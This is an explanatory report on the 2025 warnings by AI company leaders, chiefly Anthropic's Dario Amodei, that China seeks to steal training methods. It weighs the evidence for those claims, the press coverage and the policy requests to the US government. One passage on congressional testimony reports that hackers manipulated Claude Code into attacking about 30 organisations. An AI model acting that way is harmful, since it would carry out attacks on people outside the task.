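# The 2025 warnings by AI company leaders that China is spying on them for algorithmic secrets

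## What are algorithmic secrets, and why might a state want to steal them?

In 2025, leaders of American companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models warned that China was trying to steal the methods behind those models, and asked the US government for help. The best-known warning came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". How seriously to take the warnings depends partly on what such a secret is, how it could leave a company, and what it would be worth to whoever obtained it.

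An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method, setting or piece of code that lets a developer train or run a better model for the same cost. Developers train a language model such as Claude in stages. In the first, pretraining, they pass a huge body of text through a network of adjustable numbers, and software adjusts the numbers until the network predicts the next piece of text well. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever led to good answers. The final numbers are called the model's weights. Training occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and researchers call the amount of calculation "compute".

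Before Amodei's remark, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had listed "key algorithmic secrets" alongside weights as things China could steal, in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, instead uses the term "algorithmic insights", which it defines as techniques and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public. Such a method can also be a trade secret under American law if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, according to Brookings' *Can AI systems create trade secrets that no human is aware of*. Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government is economic espionage.

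### What the secrets look like

Companies do not publish their current secrets, so the clearest examples are old ones that have since become public. One concerns the training recipe, the set of choices that governs a training run. A developer has to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger network and more text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Amodei published a rule that favoured a bigger network. Two years later researchers at DeepMind published a correction short enough to state in one sentence: network and text should grow in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, at 2023 levels of compute, a developer using the older rule would need 3.7 times as much compute as one using the corrected rule to get the same result. The estimate assumes that developers did follow the older rule,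 which outsiders cannot check for most models.

Another kind of secret is the data mixture, meaning which text a company uses, what it filters out, and in what proportions it combines the rest. A company can keep these choices secret even if the text itself is public. An early public collection held about nine billion tokens (word fragments) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later ones draw on scrapes of the whole internet and use a trained classifier to predict which pages will make a model better. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested old and new data with old and new model designs, and found that data accounted for more of the gain in pretraining efficiency between 2019 and 2025.

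Some of the most valuable methods come from reinforcement learning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a spy who obtains reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, before its publication. The spy's employer would not gain a new model, but could make every model it trained afterwards much more useful. A later example is the training behind "reasoning" models, which learn to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. In January 2025 Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this kind of training was so new that raising the spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. When so little spending brings such large gains, knowing the method matters more than owning the chips.

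### Methods, weights and answers, and how a thief could get each

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips to run it can use the model at once and adapt it, without doing their own research. Amodei told the podcast ChinaTalk in February 2025 that running a stolen model is fairly easy but building its successor from it is substantially harder, because its makers had optimised it for their own machines. A method is useful only once somebody trains a model with it, but it then works for successive generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some methods are in certain respects more valuable strategically than any single model, though they also point out that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

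Hackers who break into a company's network can steal weights or methods, but methods are found in many more places. The RAND researchers describe an invented company with a training recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved compute. When a researcher on another team asks about it, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher downloads it to a laptop. A hacker can then get the recipe by compromising any one of those employees' accounts. Because weights are a large file stored on a few servers, a company can watch for unusually large transfers, but someone can obtain a recipe through an email or, as the same RAND team put it, through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

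Insiders are a particular risk to algorithmic secrets because an engineer can memorise a short method, but not a file of weights. An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who passes secrets on. Twenty specialists in AI and security advised the RAND team, and they consistently named human intelligence as their top worry. This included bribery, extortion, placing a recruit in a job at the company, and indiscretion at conferences and parties.

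The quietest way to obtain algorithmic secrets is to hire a rival's researcher, who brings along what they know. It is hard to enforce the distinction between general skill and a former employer's secrets. The specialists rated former employees as a feasible source even for an amateur with a budget of $1,000.

Querying a model requires no break-in. A customer can train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation, but this imitates the model's behaviour without revealing the code behind it. Some methods are visible from outside. Once o1 was on sale, everyone knew that training a model to reason at length was worth trying. But a subtle change to the training procedure may leave no visible trace, in which case a state could learn of it only through the other routes.

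### How a few lines of code could be worth $100 million

Amodei did not show a calculation for the figure in his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, but he did say that the cost of producing a model of a given level falls roughly fourfold a year as methods improve. Spread evenly over twelve months, that is an efficiency gain of about 12 per cent a month (1.122¹² ≈ 4). A trick worth one month of this progress would cut the cost of a $1 billion training run to about $891 million ($1 billion divided by 1.122), saving about $109 million. This is an illustration, not Amodei's own calculation, but it shows that a secret could be worth that much without being a miraculous discovery.

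Such a trick is fairly modest by Amodei's own scale. In his January essay, he calls this kind of improvement a "compute multiplier" and reports that every frontier company regularly finds them, often small ones of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. A multiplier of 1.2 would save $167 million on the billion-dollar run.

The saving depends mostly on the size of the training run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's main model of 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Amodei, and on a $30 million run the same trick saves about $3 million. So in early 2025, a secret could be worth $100 million only if a company would use it on many runs or on much larger future ones. Spending has since risen, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone,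 of which $100 million is about one per cent.

A state would measure the gain from an algorithmic secret in chips. According to press reports in early 2025, DeepSeek, the leading Chinese developer, had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which Amodei valued at roughly $1 billion. A 12 per cent gain in efficiency would be equivalent to adding 6,000 chips to that fleet, worth about $120 million. US export controls limit sales of advanced chips to China and make those extra chips hard to buy at any price, so the method could be worth more than that to a Chinese developer.

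### Does research support the fourfold figure?

Amodei's essay presents the number as a guess, up from the 1.68-fold a year his team estimated in 2020, and attributes falling costs to better hardware as well as better methods. Measurements since 2020 are mostly consistent with it. The standard estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, covers 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes it as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates four- to eightfold, also with wide margins. The reviewer in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes a best guess of tenfold and would not be surprised by twofold or fiftyfold.

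So fourfold is a reasonable middle figure, although the ranges are wide enough that many other figures would be reasonable too. The worked example holds fairly well despite this uncertainty. If costs fall 2.1-fold a year, a month's progress saves $60 million on the billion-dollar run, and if they fall tenfold, it saves $175 million.

A harder problem for the argument about secrets is that a large part of the measured progress was never secret for long. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The researchers also trained models of increasing size to see which improvements grow with scale, and extrapolated the results to the compute of 2023. They estimate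 that efficiency has risen about 2.1-fold a year since 2012, and that 88 per cent of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) comes from two changes: the corrected rule for dividing compute, and the switch to the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. The extrapolation is bold, as Epoch AI objects, because it extends results from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also do not cover data or reinforcement learning, where today's secrets may well lie.

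*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), by a second MIT group, tried to separate what companies share from what they keep to themselves by analysing 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress common to the whole field cut the compute needed for a given test score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or somewhat over threefold a year, which is close to Amodei's number. The group also found lasting differences between companies. Among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, but at the frontier, the amount of compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Their "secret sauce" is whatever remains after accounting for compute and release date, so it includes good engineering and good data along with anything a spy could steal. Even so, the result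 suggests that stolen methods would do more to reduce the compute a follower needs than to put it in the lead.

### Why a stolen method may be worth less to the thief

An algorithmic secret is most valuable while others lack it. If frontier companies regularly find multipliers of 1.2, a trick worth 1.12 will probably not stay exclusive for long, and a thief's own staff might soon have found it anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that an insight stays useful for anywhere from weeks to years. DeepSeek released a reasoning model about four months after o1-preview, and Amodei described it as essentially a replication of OpenAI's work. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities halves every two months. That is the highest published estimate and rests on subjective weights, but if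 it is even roughly right, secrets from a year ago are worth little.

Staff also carry methods from company to company without any state's involvement. Amodei worked at Google and then at OpenAI before leaving with colleagues to found Anthropic, and the group brought an early understanding of how models improve with scale. A method that five American companies share through such moves is less secret, but a foreign intelligence service also has five places to look for it.

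A stolen training recipe helps only an organisation with the chips, data and engineers to use it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress, although a thief without them could sell it to someone better equipped. Many of the most valuable methods help only in very large training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that in small-scale tests such methods did nothing for the model or made it slightly worse, so a thief with few chips could not confirm that a stolen method was genuine. The gains from different methods also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues expected a factor of 21.7 from multiplying the separate gains of the improvements they tested, but measured 7.9 when they combined them. A developer that already has good methods should expect a similarly reduced gain from a stolen one.

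None of this would have stopped DeepSeek. Its reported chip fleet was within a factor of two or three of Amodei's guess for the large American companies, and he called its engineers very talented. A developer in that position could use a stolen method immediately, and the main limit on the method's value was time.

### The setting in early 2025

DeepSeek was also the reason Washington was paying attention. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, came close to the best American models on some tasks, for a reported final training cost of about $6 million, excluding the research behind it. The reasoning model R1 followed in January 2025, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. Some commentators concluded that export controls on chips had failed. Amodei replied that DeepSeek's costs were in line with the usual yearly decline, that some of its chips predated the bans or fell outside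 them, and that the controls mattered more than ever. The Biden administration had just added a "diffusion rule" sorting countries into three tiers of access to American chips, and the new Trump administration was deciding what to do with it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had also invited comments on an AI Action Plan, and Anthropic had recently submitted its proposals when Amodei took the stage in March.

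## What did the executives say, and how specific were they?

Amodei's espionage warning of 10 March was seven sentences long. He gave it in an interview with Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, before about 150 people in the hall and 350 online. About half an hour in, Froman asked about the proposals that Anthropic had just sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Amodei began with three on security. The first was to keep the export controls on chips, which he called the most important national security policy in any field. The second was for the government to keep testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. The third concerned industrial espionage, which he said they had not yet discussed.

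### The remark of 10 March

In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, which the Council marks as uncorrected, Amodei begins by saying that China "is known for large-scale industrial espionage". He adds that Anthropic is improving its security under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how capable the company's models are. After mentioning $100 million secrets, he says he is "sure that there are folks trying to steal them", and that "they may be succeeding". He ends by calling for more help from the US government but does not describe it.

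These claims differ in strength. Amodei relied on what his audience already believed about China to support the claim that it wants the secrets. He was certain that somebody was attempting theft, but he described success only as a possibility.

Amodei also didn't say who was behind the attempts. He had just mentioned China, so "folks" most naturally means people working for China, but that could cover an intelligence service, a Chinese AI company acting on its own, or an employee hoping to sell what he knows. A company would guard against a foreign intelligence service differently than against an employee selling secrets. Amodei named no intelligence service, incident, date or stolen item, and he didn't say whether the attempts he was sure of were aimed at Anthropic or at another company.

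People tend to say "I'm sure that there are" about things they have inferred. A chief executive whose staff had caught an intruder would more naturally have said so or kept quiet, though this reading is only a guess from the wording. The inference is reasonable, because the secrets are valuable and hard to guard and China has a reputation for this kind of theft, so it would be surprising if nobody had tried. But an outsider without access to Anthropic's security logs could have drawn the same conclusion.

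Seven audience members then asked questions, but none asked what the warning was based on. Alan Raul, a lawyer who lectures at Harvard, came closest, asking how AI companies deal with the intelligence agencies. Amodei replied that company security was one of the topics they discussed. If Anthropic was worried about a digital attack or an insider, he said, it would "often talk to the national security community about that". He spoke conditionally and mentioned no actual attack. His reply shows that Anthropic had a private channel to people with access to secret intelligence, so he may have known of incidents he was not free to describe, but the conversations may equally have been general briefings.

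### What he said about DeepSeek the same evening

DeepSeek was the obvious place to look for signs that China had been stealing American training methods on a large scale. Froman asked whether its success was a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Washington in 1957. Amodei repeated his view from January that DeepSeek was "literally just another data point on the cost reduction curve". But he was worried by the company's skill. He said a Chinese company had for the first time produced "the same kind of engineering innovations" as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

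Amodei alleged that smugglers had supplied some of DeepSeek's chips, but he did not suggest that the company had stolen methods. In his January essay, he had already called many claims about the threat to American leadership in AI "greatly overstated".

None of this rules out theft. A developer can keep pace with the usual trend partly by copying others. Amodei also had a reason to stress the trend, because his defence of export controls depended on DeepSeek's low costs being ordinary. Still, a story about stolen secrets would have best supported the request he made a few minutes later. He probably did not tell one because he had no evidence that DeepSeek's methods were stolen.

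### How the press retold it

Most people met the remark through the technology news site TechCrunch, or through other outlets' summaries of its article. TechCrunch wrote that companies like Anthropic were "almost certainly being targeted", and attributed the point to Amodei. *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*, from the Ukrainian outlet Mezha, and *TechCrunch - Anthropic*, from the Greek outlet Liberal.gr, repeat the claim and credit TechCrunch. TechCrunch's "almost certainly" is slightly weaker than Amodei's "sure", but its article tied the attempts to China more explicitly than he had, which was a fair reading of what he meant.

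Other outlets went further. Mezha put "Chinese spies" in its headline. Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats* referred to "Chinese agents" who "could potentially access" the secrets, which is more definite than Amodei was about who the thief was but less definite about whether the theft had happened. Liberal.gr presented the spies' access as a fact in its headline but as a possibility in the article's first sentence.

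Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* changed Amodei's warning the most. It reported that he assumes "foreign intelligence agencies" have his company in their sights and that "there have already been successes" in obtaining sensitive information. Amodei had described a possible theft by unnamed people. The article also reported that AI was already writing 90 per cent of code, when Amodei had predicted that this would happen within three to six months. Anyone who cites the March warning as a report of successful spying is probably relying on a summary like this one.

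Anthropic declined to comment to TechCrunch on the remarks and pointed to its OSTP submission, according to Liberal.gr. This is weak evidence for or against a specific incident, because a company would respond the same way if investigators had asked it to keep quiet, if it feared alarming its customers, or if it had no incident to report.

### The February interview

Amodei had discussed the same danger about five weeks earlier, in an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast dated 5 February. The host, Jordan Schneider, reminded him of his 2023 statement that a state would succeed in stealing a model's weights if it made this a top priority. Amodei said that protecting the most powerful models from theft by state actors for two years would be "quite challenging", but possible with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves. He expected the models to become good at defending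 computer networks.

The two-year figure comes from an argument about safety. Amodei does not believe any law or treaty can bind both American and Chinese developers the way a US law can bind American ones. If the two countries are level, he argues, neither can risk slowing down, however dangerous the technology becomes. If the US is two years ahead, it can use perhaps six months of that lead to make its models safe. Export controls are meant to create the lead, and theft could erase it. He expected the critical period to fall in 2026 and 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. By this reasoning, it is worth warning about spies before any are caught, because the lead may be gone by the time a theft is discovered.

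Schneider doubted that the government could help protect AI companies, since Chinese hackers had got into the email of Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary under President Biden, and could listen to American phone calls. He then asked how much know-how a thief would need to use a stolen model, and Amodei answered that question but not the doubt about government help. The objection is serious because Amodei hoped to hold off state actors partly with the help of the agencies whose record Schneider was questioning.

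Amodei openly described Anthropic's security at the time as strong but fairly ordinary for a technology company. The next level of its Responsible Scaling Policy was supposed to stop capable thieves who were not working for a state, and only the two levels above that dealt with states. This makes the words "may be succeeding" easier to believe, because a company whose policy did not yet require it to keep out a foreign intelligence service could hardly have been confident that none had got in.

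Amodei did not claim in the interview that anyone had got in, however. When Schneider asked about distillation, Amodei brought up the reports that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of OpenAI's models, but said he had not looked closely at the evidence and could not say whether it was accurate. He did not cast suspicion on Chinese researchers, and said his concern was with authoritarian government. He welcomed talented people from anywhere, and hoped first that DeepSeek's engineers would come to work for Anthropic or another American company.

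He was far more precise about chips. He described three types that DeepSeek reportedly owned, including about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100, the standard chip in the US. He said the H100s must have reached China through smugglers or through a shell company buying in another country. He explained which export rule had let in a second type and when the government closed the gap. He named his source, the research firm SemiAnalysis, and warned that DeepSeek had confirmed none of it. A listener could check nearly all of these details, but found nothing similar to check in his February or March remarks about espionage.

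In February Amodei talked about the theft of finished models as something to prevent in future. By March he was talking about algorithmic secrets, and was sure that people were trying to steal them. He may have learned something between the interviews. A more mundane explanation is that the interviewers asked different questions. Schneider had asked him how to keep a lead over several years, while Froman asked him to list Anthropic's requests to the government, and a request for help sounds more urgent if the danger is already present.

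### Alexandr Wang and Sam Altman

Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which is not a frontier developer but supplies training data to several, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and also works for the US military. On 1 May 2025 he spoke about competition with China at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and said nothing about spying. In CSIS's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), he calls the latest models from DeepSeek and Alibaba world-class, and notes that their makers had far fewer chips than American companies. He credits "a lot of algorithmic advances" and an economy better organised to supply data. Politeness towards Beijing cannot explain the omission, because in the same conversation he described a Communist Party master plan for AI going back to 2017 or 2018, and said that the Chinese military had signed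 more than 81 contracts with AI companies the year before. Asked what the White House should do, he proposed a national reserve of data, more energy, AI agents throughout government and training for workers, but not protection for companies' secrets.

He had discussed ways to prevent AI espionage in an earlier ChinaTalk interview, *How could AI change the global balance of power?* His praise for Chinese developers does not rule out theft, because they can make real advances and also benefit from stolen methods. But an executive who thought spying was a main cause of China's progress would probably have mentioned it to an audience of national security specialists.

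In June, Fortune (2025) reported that Wang was joining Meta's new "superintelligence" team as part of a deal in which Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale. He made his May remarks while he was still at Scale, so they do not count as a statement by Meta.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters in August 2025 that he was "worried about China" and that the US might be underestimating its progress. According to Malik (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Worried' About China's AI Progress*, one of his reasons was that China could probably outpace the US in building the capacity to run AI models. He also doubted that export controls on chips would be enough to hold China back. His warning was about competition, and he does not appear to have publicly alleged Chinese espionage in 2025.

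OpenAI said more than Altman did. It had accused DeepSeek of distillation in January, and in July the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had tightened its security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) connected the change to claims that Chinese AI companies had targeted OpenAI. Nobody from OpenAI put their name to those claims in the report, so they carry less weight than a public statement by Altman would have.

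### The statements compared

The table grades each statement by the most specific thing the speaker said.

| Speaker and date | Actor named | Thing at risk | Stage asserted | Evidence offered | Words of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, ChinaTalk, 5 February | State actors, with China as the main concern | Finished models | Future attempts | None | Prevention "quite challenging" but possible |
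| Amodei, Council on Foreign Relations, 10 March | China by reputation; the thieves are "folks" | Algorithmic secrets | Attempts, possibly success | China's reputation | "Sure" of attempts; "may be" for success |
| Amodei, answer to Raul, same evening | None | Not specified | Conditional worry about hacking or insiders | None | "If we're worried" |
| Wang, CSIS, 1 May | No espionage claim | – | – | – | – |
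| Altman, to reporters, August | No espionage claim | – | – | – | "Worried" about China's capacity |

Amodei was most certain that someone is trying to steal secrets from AI companies, which is the hardest of his claims to test. Nobody can disprove that an unnamed person is trying to steal something from one of several companies, and few security specialists would want to. He said only "may be" about whether China has obtained important methods, the claim that would change policy. His caution is to his credit, because he could easily have implied more to an audience ready to believe it, but it also means the March remark cannot serve as evidence of a successful theft.

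The remark is weak evidence that Anthropic knew of a theft, because Amodei would probably have made it anyway. Suppose that a chief executive who knew of a theft would give such a warning 90 per cent of the time, and that one who knew of none would give it 80 per cent of the time, because the danger is obvious and his company wants help. Someone who had thought it 50 per cent likely that Anthropic knew of a theft should then move to about 53 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.7). The numbers are invented, but the chance that Amodei would give the warning without knowing of a theft must be high, since he had been saying since 2023 that a determined state could steal a model.

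Naming an incident would have told listeners far more, because an executive who knew of none could not honestly have done so. Companies have good reasons to withhold one, since publishing the details of a break-in can show the intruder what the company has noticed, and may upset customers or disrupt an investigation. But Amodei could have said, at little risk, whether the attempts he had in mind involved hacking or the recruitment of staff, for example, or whether Anthropic itself had detected any. Either would have helped other developers decide what to guard against first.

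American officials later made a more specific accusation, though about a different activity. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese AI developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil models such as Claude and GPT, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Because the agencies named a method and its targets, Beijing could respond to the specific claim. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

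## What did the companies ask the government to do, and what did they get?

On 10 March, Amodei did not describe the help he wanted from the government, but Anthropic had put its requests in writing four days earlier. The White House received more than 10,000 replies to its request for ideas for the AI Action Plan, according to *Trump's Plan for AI* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for help against theft in their replies, but they gave more space to other matters, such as chips, electricity and government purchases of AI.

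### Anthropic's paper of 6 March

About one of the ten pages that Anthropic (2025) sent to OSTP is about the security of American AI companies. Anthropic argued that a frontier model is an attractive target partly because it is worth billions of dollars, and partly because export controls deny some countries the chips to train their own. Someone who steals the model's weights gets a trained model without needing those chips. One successful theft could therefore "significantly harm the entire export control regime".

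In this section, Anthropic referred to "sophisticated threat actors" and nations subject to export controls, without naming China. Readers in Washington would take these terms to include China, which Anthropic named elsewhere, for example when it discussed chip smuggling.

Anthropic's omission of algorithmic secrets matters more. It wrote about the theft of finished models, and came closest to mentioning methods when it used the phrase "refined intellectual property" for what a thief would gain from a stolen model. Its argument about export controls would have applied to methods too. But officials who read only this paper would not have learned that Anthropic's chief executive was sure people were trying to steal algorithmic secrets that were a few lines long.

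This does not show that Amodei exaggerated four days later. The theft of weights was the more familiar worry in AI policy, and a speaker may choose a more vivid example than staff drafting a policy paper would. But if Anthropic had recently discovered an attempt to steal its methods, it would have had good reason to include methods in its request for help, even without describing the attempt.

In the paper, Anthropic also wanted the country to build 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and warned that companies that moved abroad for electricity could expose their intellectual property to theft. It wanted the government to encourage AI companies to reveal more about how they prevent theft of their models, which would have put pressure on Anthropic as well as its rivals.

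### OpenAI and the industry's joint paper

In OpenAI's submission of 13 March, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership in which AI companies would keep the government informed about their models' risks and abilities. In return, the government would give them "classified threat intelligence" about dangers from foreign states. The submission named China in brackets, as an example: "e.g., economic espionage by China". The proposal would also have freed the companies from state laws on the security of frontier models.

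Lehane's other remarks about Chinese theft mostly concern data centres abroad. OpenAI wanted to keep the diffusion rule's three tiers, but put more countries in the top tier and remove the caps on how much computing power they could buy. This would place more American technology in foreign data centres, and Lehane acknowledged the risk of "IP theft by the PRC". His examples were the theft of weights and chip designs, and unauthorised access to data centres. He listed possible safeguards, including a ban on Chinese equipment, a ban on ties with Chinese military and intelligence services, and controls on cybersecurity, weights and personnel. He did not mention training methods or repeat OpenAI's January accusation that DeepSeek had distilled its models.

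OpenAI also asked for faster facility clearances, which allow a company to do classified work and can take a year or longer to obtain. It said it wanted them so that it could build custom models for national security agencies. A cleared company must run an insider-threat programme, so the clearances might also have improved OpenAI's security, but Lehane did not make that argument.

Neither company cited an incident of spying, partly because of the format. Lehane states on his cover page that the document can be published and contains nothing confidential. A company that knew of a break-in would have had to report it some other way.

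Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. On 14 March the Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked the White House to support model testing, international standards and the sharing of information about national security risks. It did not mention China, theft or espionage, even though one of its working groups deals with securing frontier models. A joint paper tends to contain only what every member will accept, so the omission is weak evidence of what any one company feared.

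### Would the requests protect a few lines of code?

Anthropic's eight requests are better suited to protecting weights than methods. The table compares their likely effect on each, and combines two requests about watching foreign AI programmes.

| Anthropic's request | Effect on theft of weights | Effect on theft of a short method that many employees know |
|---|---|---|
| Classified and unclassified channels to intelligence agencies | Warns companies about hackers and their techniques | Same, and could also warn of attempts to recruit staff |
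| Faster security clearances for industry staff | Lets more people receive classified warnings | Same, but screens only the staff who apply |
| Joint monitoring of foreign AI programmes, as a top intelligence priority | May reveal a theft afterwards | May reveal a theft afterwards |
| Security standards for training and inference clusters | Protects the machines that hold the weights | Protects the copy on the cluster, but not those on laptops or in chats |
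| Standards for confidential computing | Makes copying much harder | Little |
| Security requirements in government contracts | Protects models supplied to the government | Little, unless the requirements cover research staff |
| Study of security for highly agentic models | Depends on the findings | Depends on the findings |

Confidential computing is the clearest example of a measure that would protect model weights better than training methods. A computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, so an intruder who controls the machine can read the data at that moment. Confidential computing keeps the data in a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot inspect. This would help protect a file of weights, which hardly anyone at a company needs to read directly, but the engineers who write and check a training method have to read it and can then remember it.

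Intelligence sharing would probably do the most to protect algorithmic secrets, because the specialists who advised RAND worried most about human spies. A company is unlikely to discover on its own that a friendly recruiter works for a foreign intelligence service, but the FBI may already know. However, Anthropic specified only conventional intelligence on cyberattacks and reports of malicious use of AI models, and did not ask for warnings about spies approaching its staff.

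Security clearances could help guard against insider spying, because investigators look into an applicant's finances and foreign contacts. But Anthropic wanted them "to aid collaboration" with the agencies, which would involve only a small part of its staff. Screening every researcher this way would be impractical, since the government normally clears only US citizens. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said at a June 2025 hearing that 70 per cent of America's AI researchers were born or educated abroad (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

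None of the eight requests deals directly with insiders. Anthropic could have asked for guidance on vetting staff, briefings for researchers on how spies recruit, or help investigating suspicious departures. OpenAI did mention personnel controls, but for data centres abroad rather than its own research teams. The omission is understandable, since a company can decide for itself who may read its code but needs the government to collect foreign intelligence. Even so, granting all eight requests would have put few new obstacles in the way of a researcher willing to sell a training recipe.

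### What Anthropic told Congress

Two Anthropic executives testified to Congress later in 2025, and neither recommended measures to protect AI companies' secrets. Jack Clark, a co-founder and the head of policy, appeared on 25 June before a House committee devoted to competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he asked for stronger export controls on chips, more government testing of models, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. His written addendum of several pages covers chips, testing, adoption, DeepSeek and energy, but not espionage against AI companies.

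Committee members were blunter than Clark, the only witness who worked for a frontier developer. John Moolenaar, the chairman, accused China of stealing intellectual property and said DeepSeek had used distilled American models. Ashley Hinson accused the Communist Party of a deliberate effort to steal American innovation. She asked about "the biggest espionage or model leakage threats", but put the question to Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, rather than to Clark. Beall answered with three concerns, none of them espionage against an AI company: the government had been slow to enforce chip controls, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips through cloud services, and they could download any weights American companies chose to publish.

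Moolenaar came close to raising the insider problem when he asked Clark how America could welcome innovators from authoritarian countries while keeping safeguards. Clark recommended skilled immigration that starts at university, saying that people who arrive earlier are more likely to bring benefits without risks. He did not mention vetting by employers. When another member asked what the country most needed to win the AI race, Clark named electricity, then computing power, then the government's capacity to set standards. He also told the committee that a federal AI law could include ways to "harden the safety and security of AI companies", but nobody asked what he meant.

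In written answers to members' questions in September, Clark (2025, *Questions for the Record*) reported that DeepSeek's R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six months, but he did not suggest that stolen methods had contributed. He attributed DeepSeek's later delays to a shortage of good chips, and he most urgently recommended stopping sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and cracking down on smuggling.

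On 2 December, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that Chinese AI companies were taking "intellectual property and trade secrets" from American ones, though by distillation rather than by hacking or recruiting staff. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) also describes a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September and attributed with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, but Chhabra did not accuse them of stealing from Anthropic.

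Congress can respond quickly to a specific incident. Anthropic published its account of the campaign on 13 November, and on 26 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked the company to testify about it.

Chhabra recommended stricter controls on chips and the machines that make them, limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips and models, and common voluntary standards for trustworthy AI among allies. Limits on access to models would make distillation harder, but none of these measures would do much to stop a hacker or an insider from taking a training method. He most wanted senators to remember that chips were the most significant factor the US could control.

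In March, Anthropic made eight requests about the security of AI companies. In two later appearances before committees concerned with China, it did not ask for any measure aimed at hackers or insiders in AI companies. Witnesses have limited time, and the government was deciding on chip exports that year, so it was natural for Anthropic to concentrate on chip exports. The company may also have raised its own security in private.

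### What the White House put in its plan

The administration's response was in one respect better suited to algorithmic secrets than the companies' own requests. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, recommended that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation help leading developers protect their innovations. It listed "malicious cyber actors" and "insider threats" among the dangers, and said the government had to address risks to the companies' talent and intellectual property. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, treats this as a measure against the theft of trade secrets.

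But the recommendation is one sentence long. The White House set no deadline or budget for it and did not describe the help, which could be anything from an occasional briefing to a team of counterintelligence officers. CSET points out that the plan's main measures were only proposals.

Three other measures resemble what Anthropic had requested. The closest is a recommendation that agencies prioritise and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The plan also proposes an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banks, hospitals and water companies already use such centres to warn one another about attacks, and Anthropic had cited them as a model. However, Anthropic had wanted channels, some of them classified, between AI companies and intelligence agencies. The White House gave the new centre the broader job of sharing information about AI-related threats across critical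 infrastructure, under the Department of Homeland Security.

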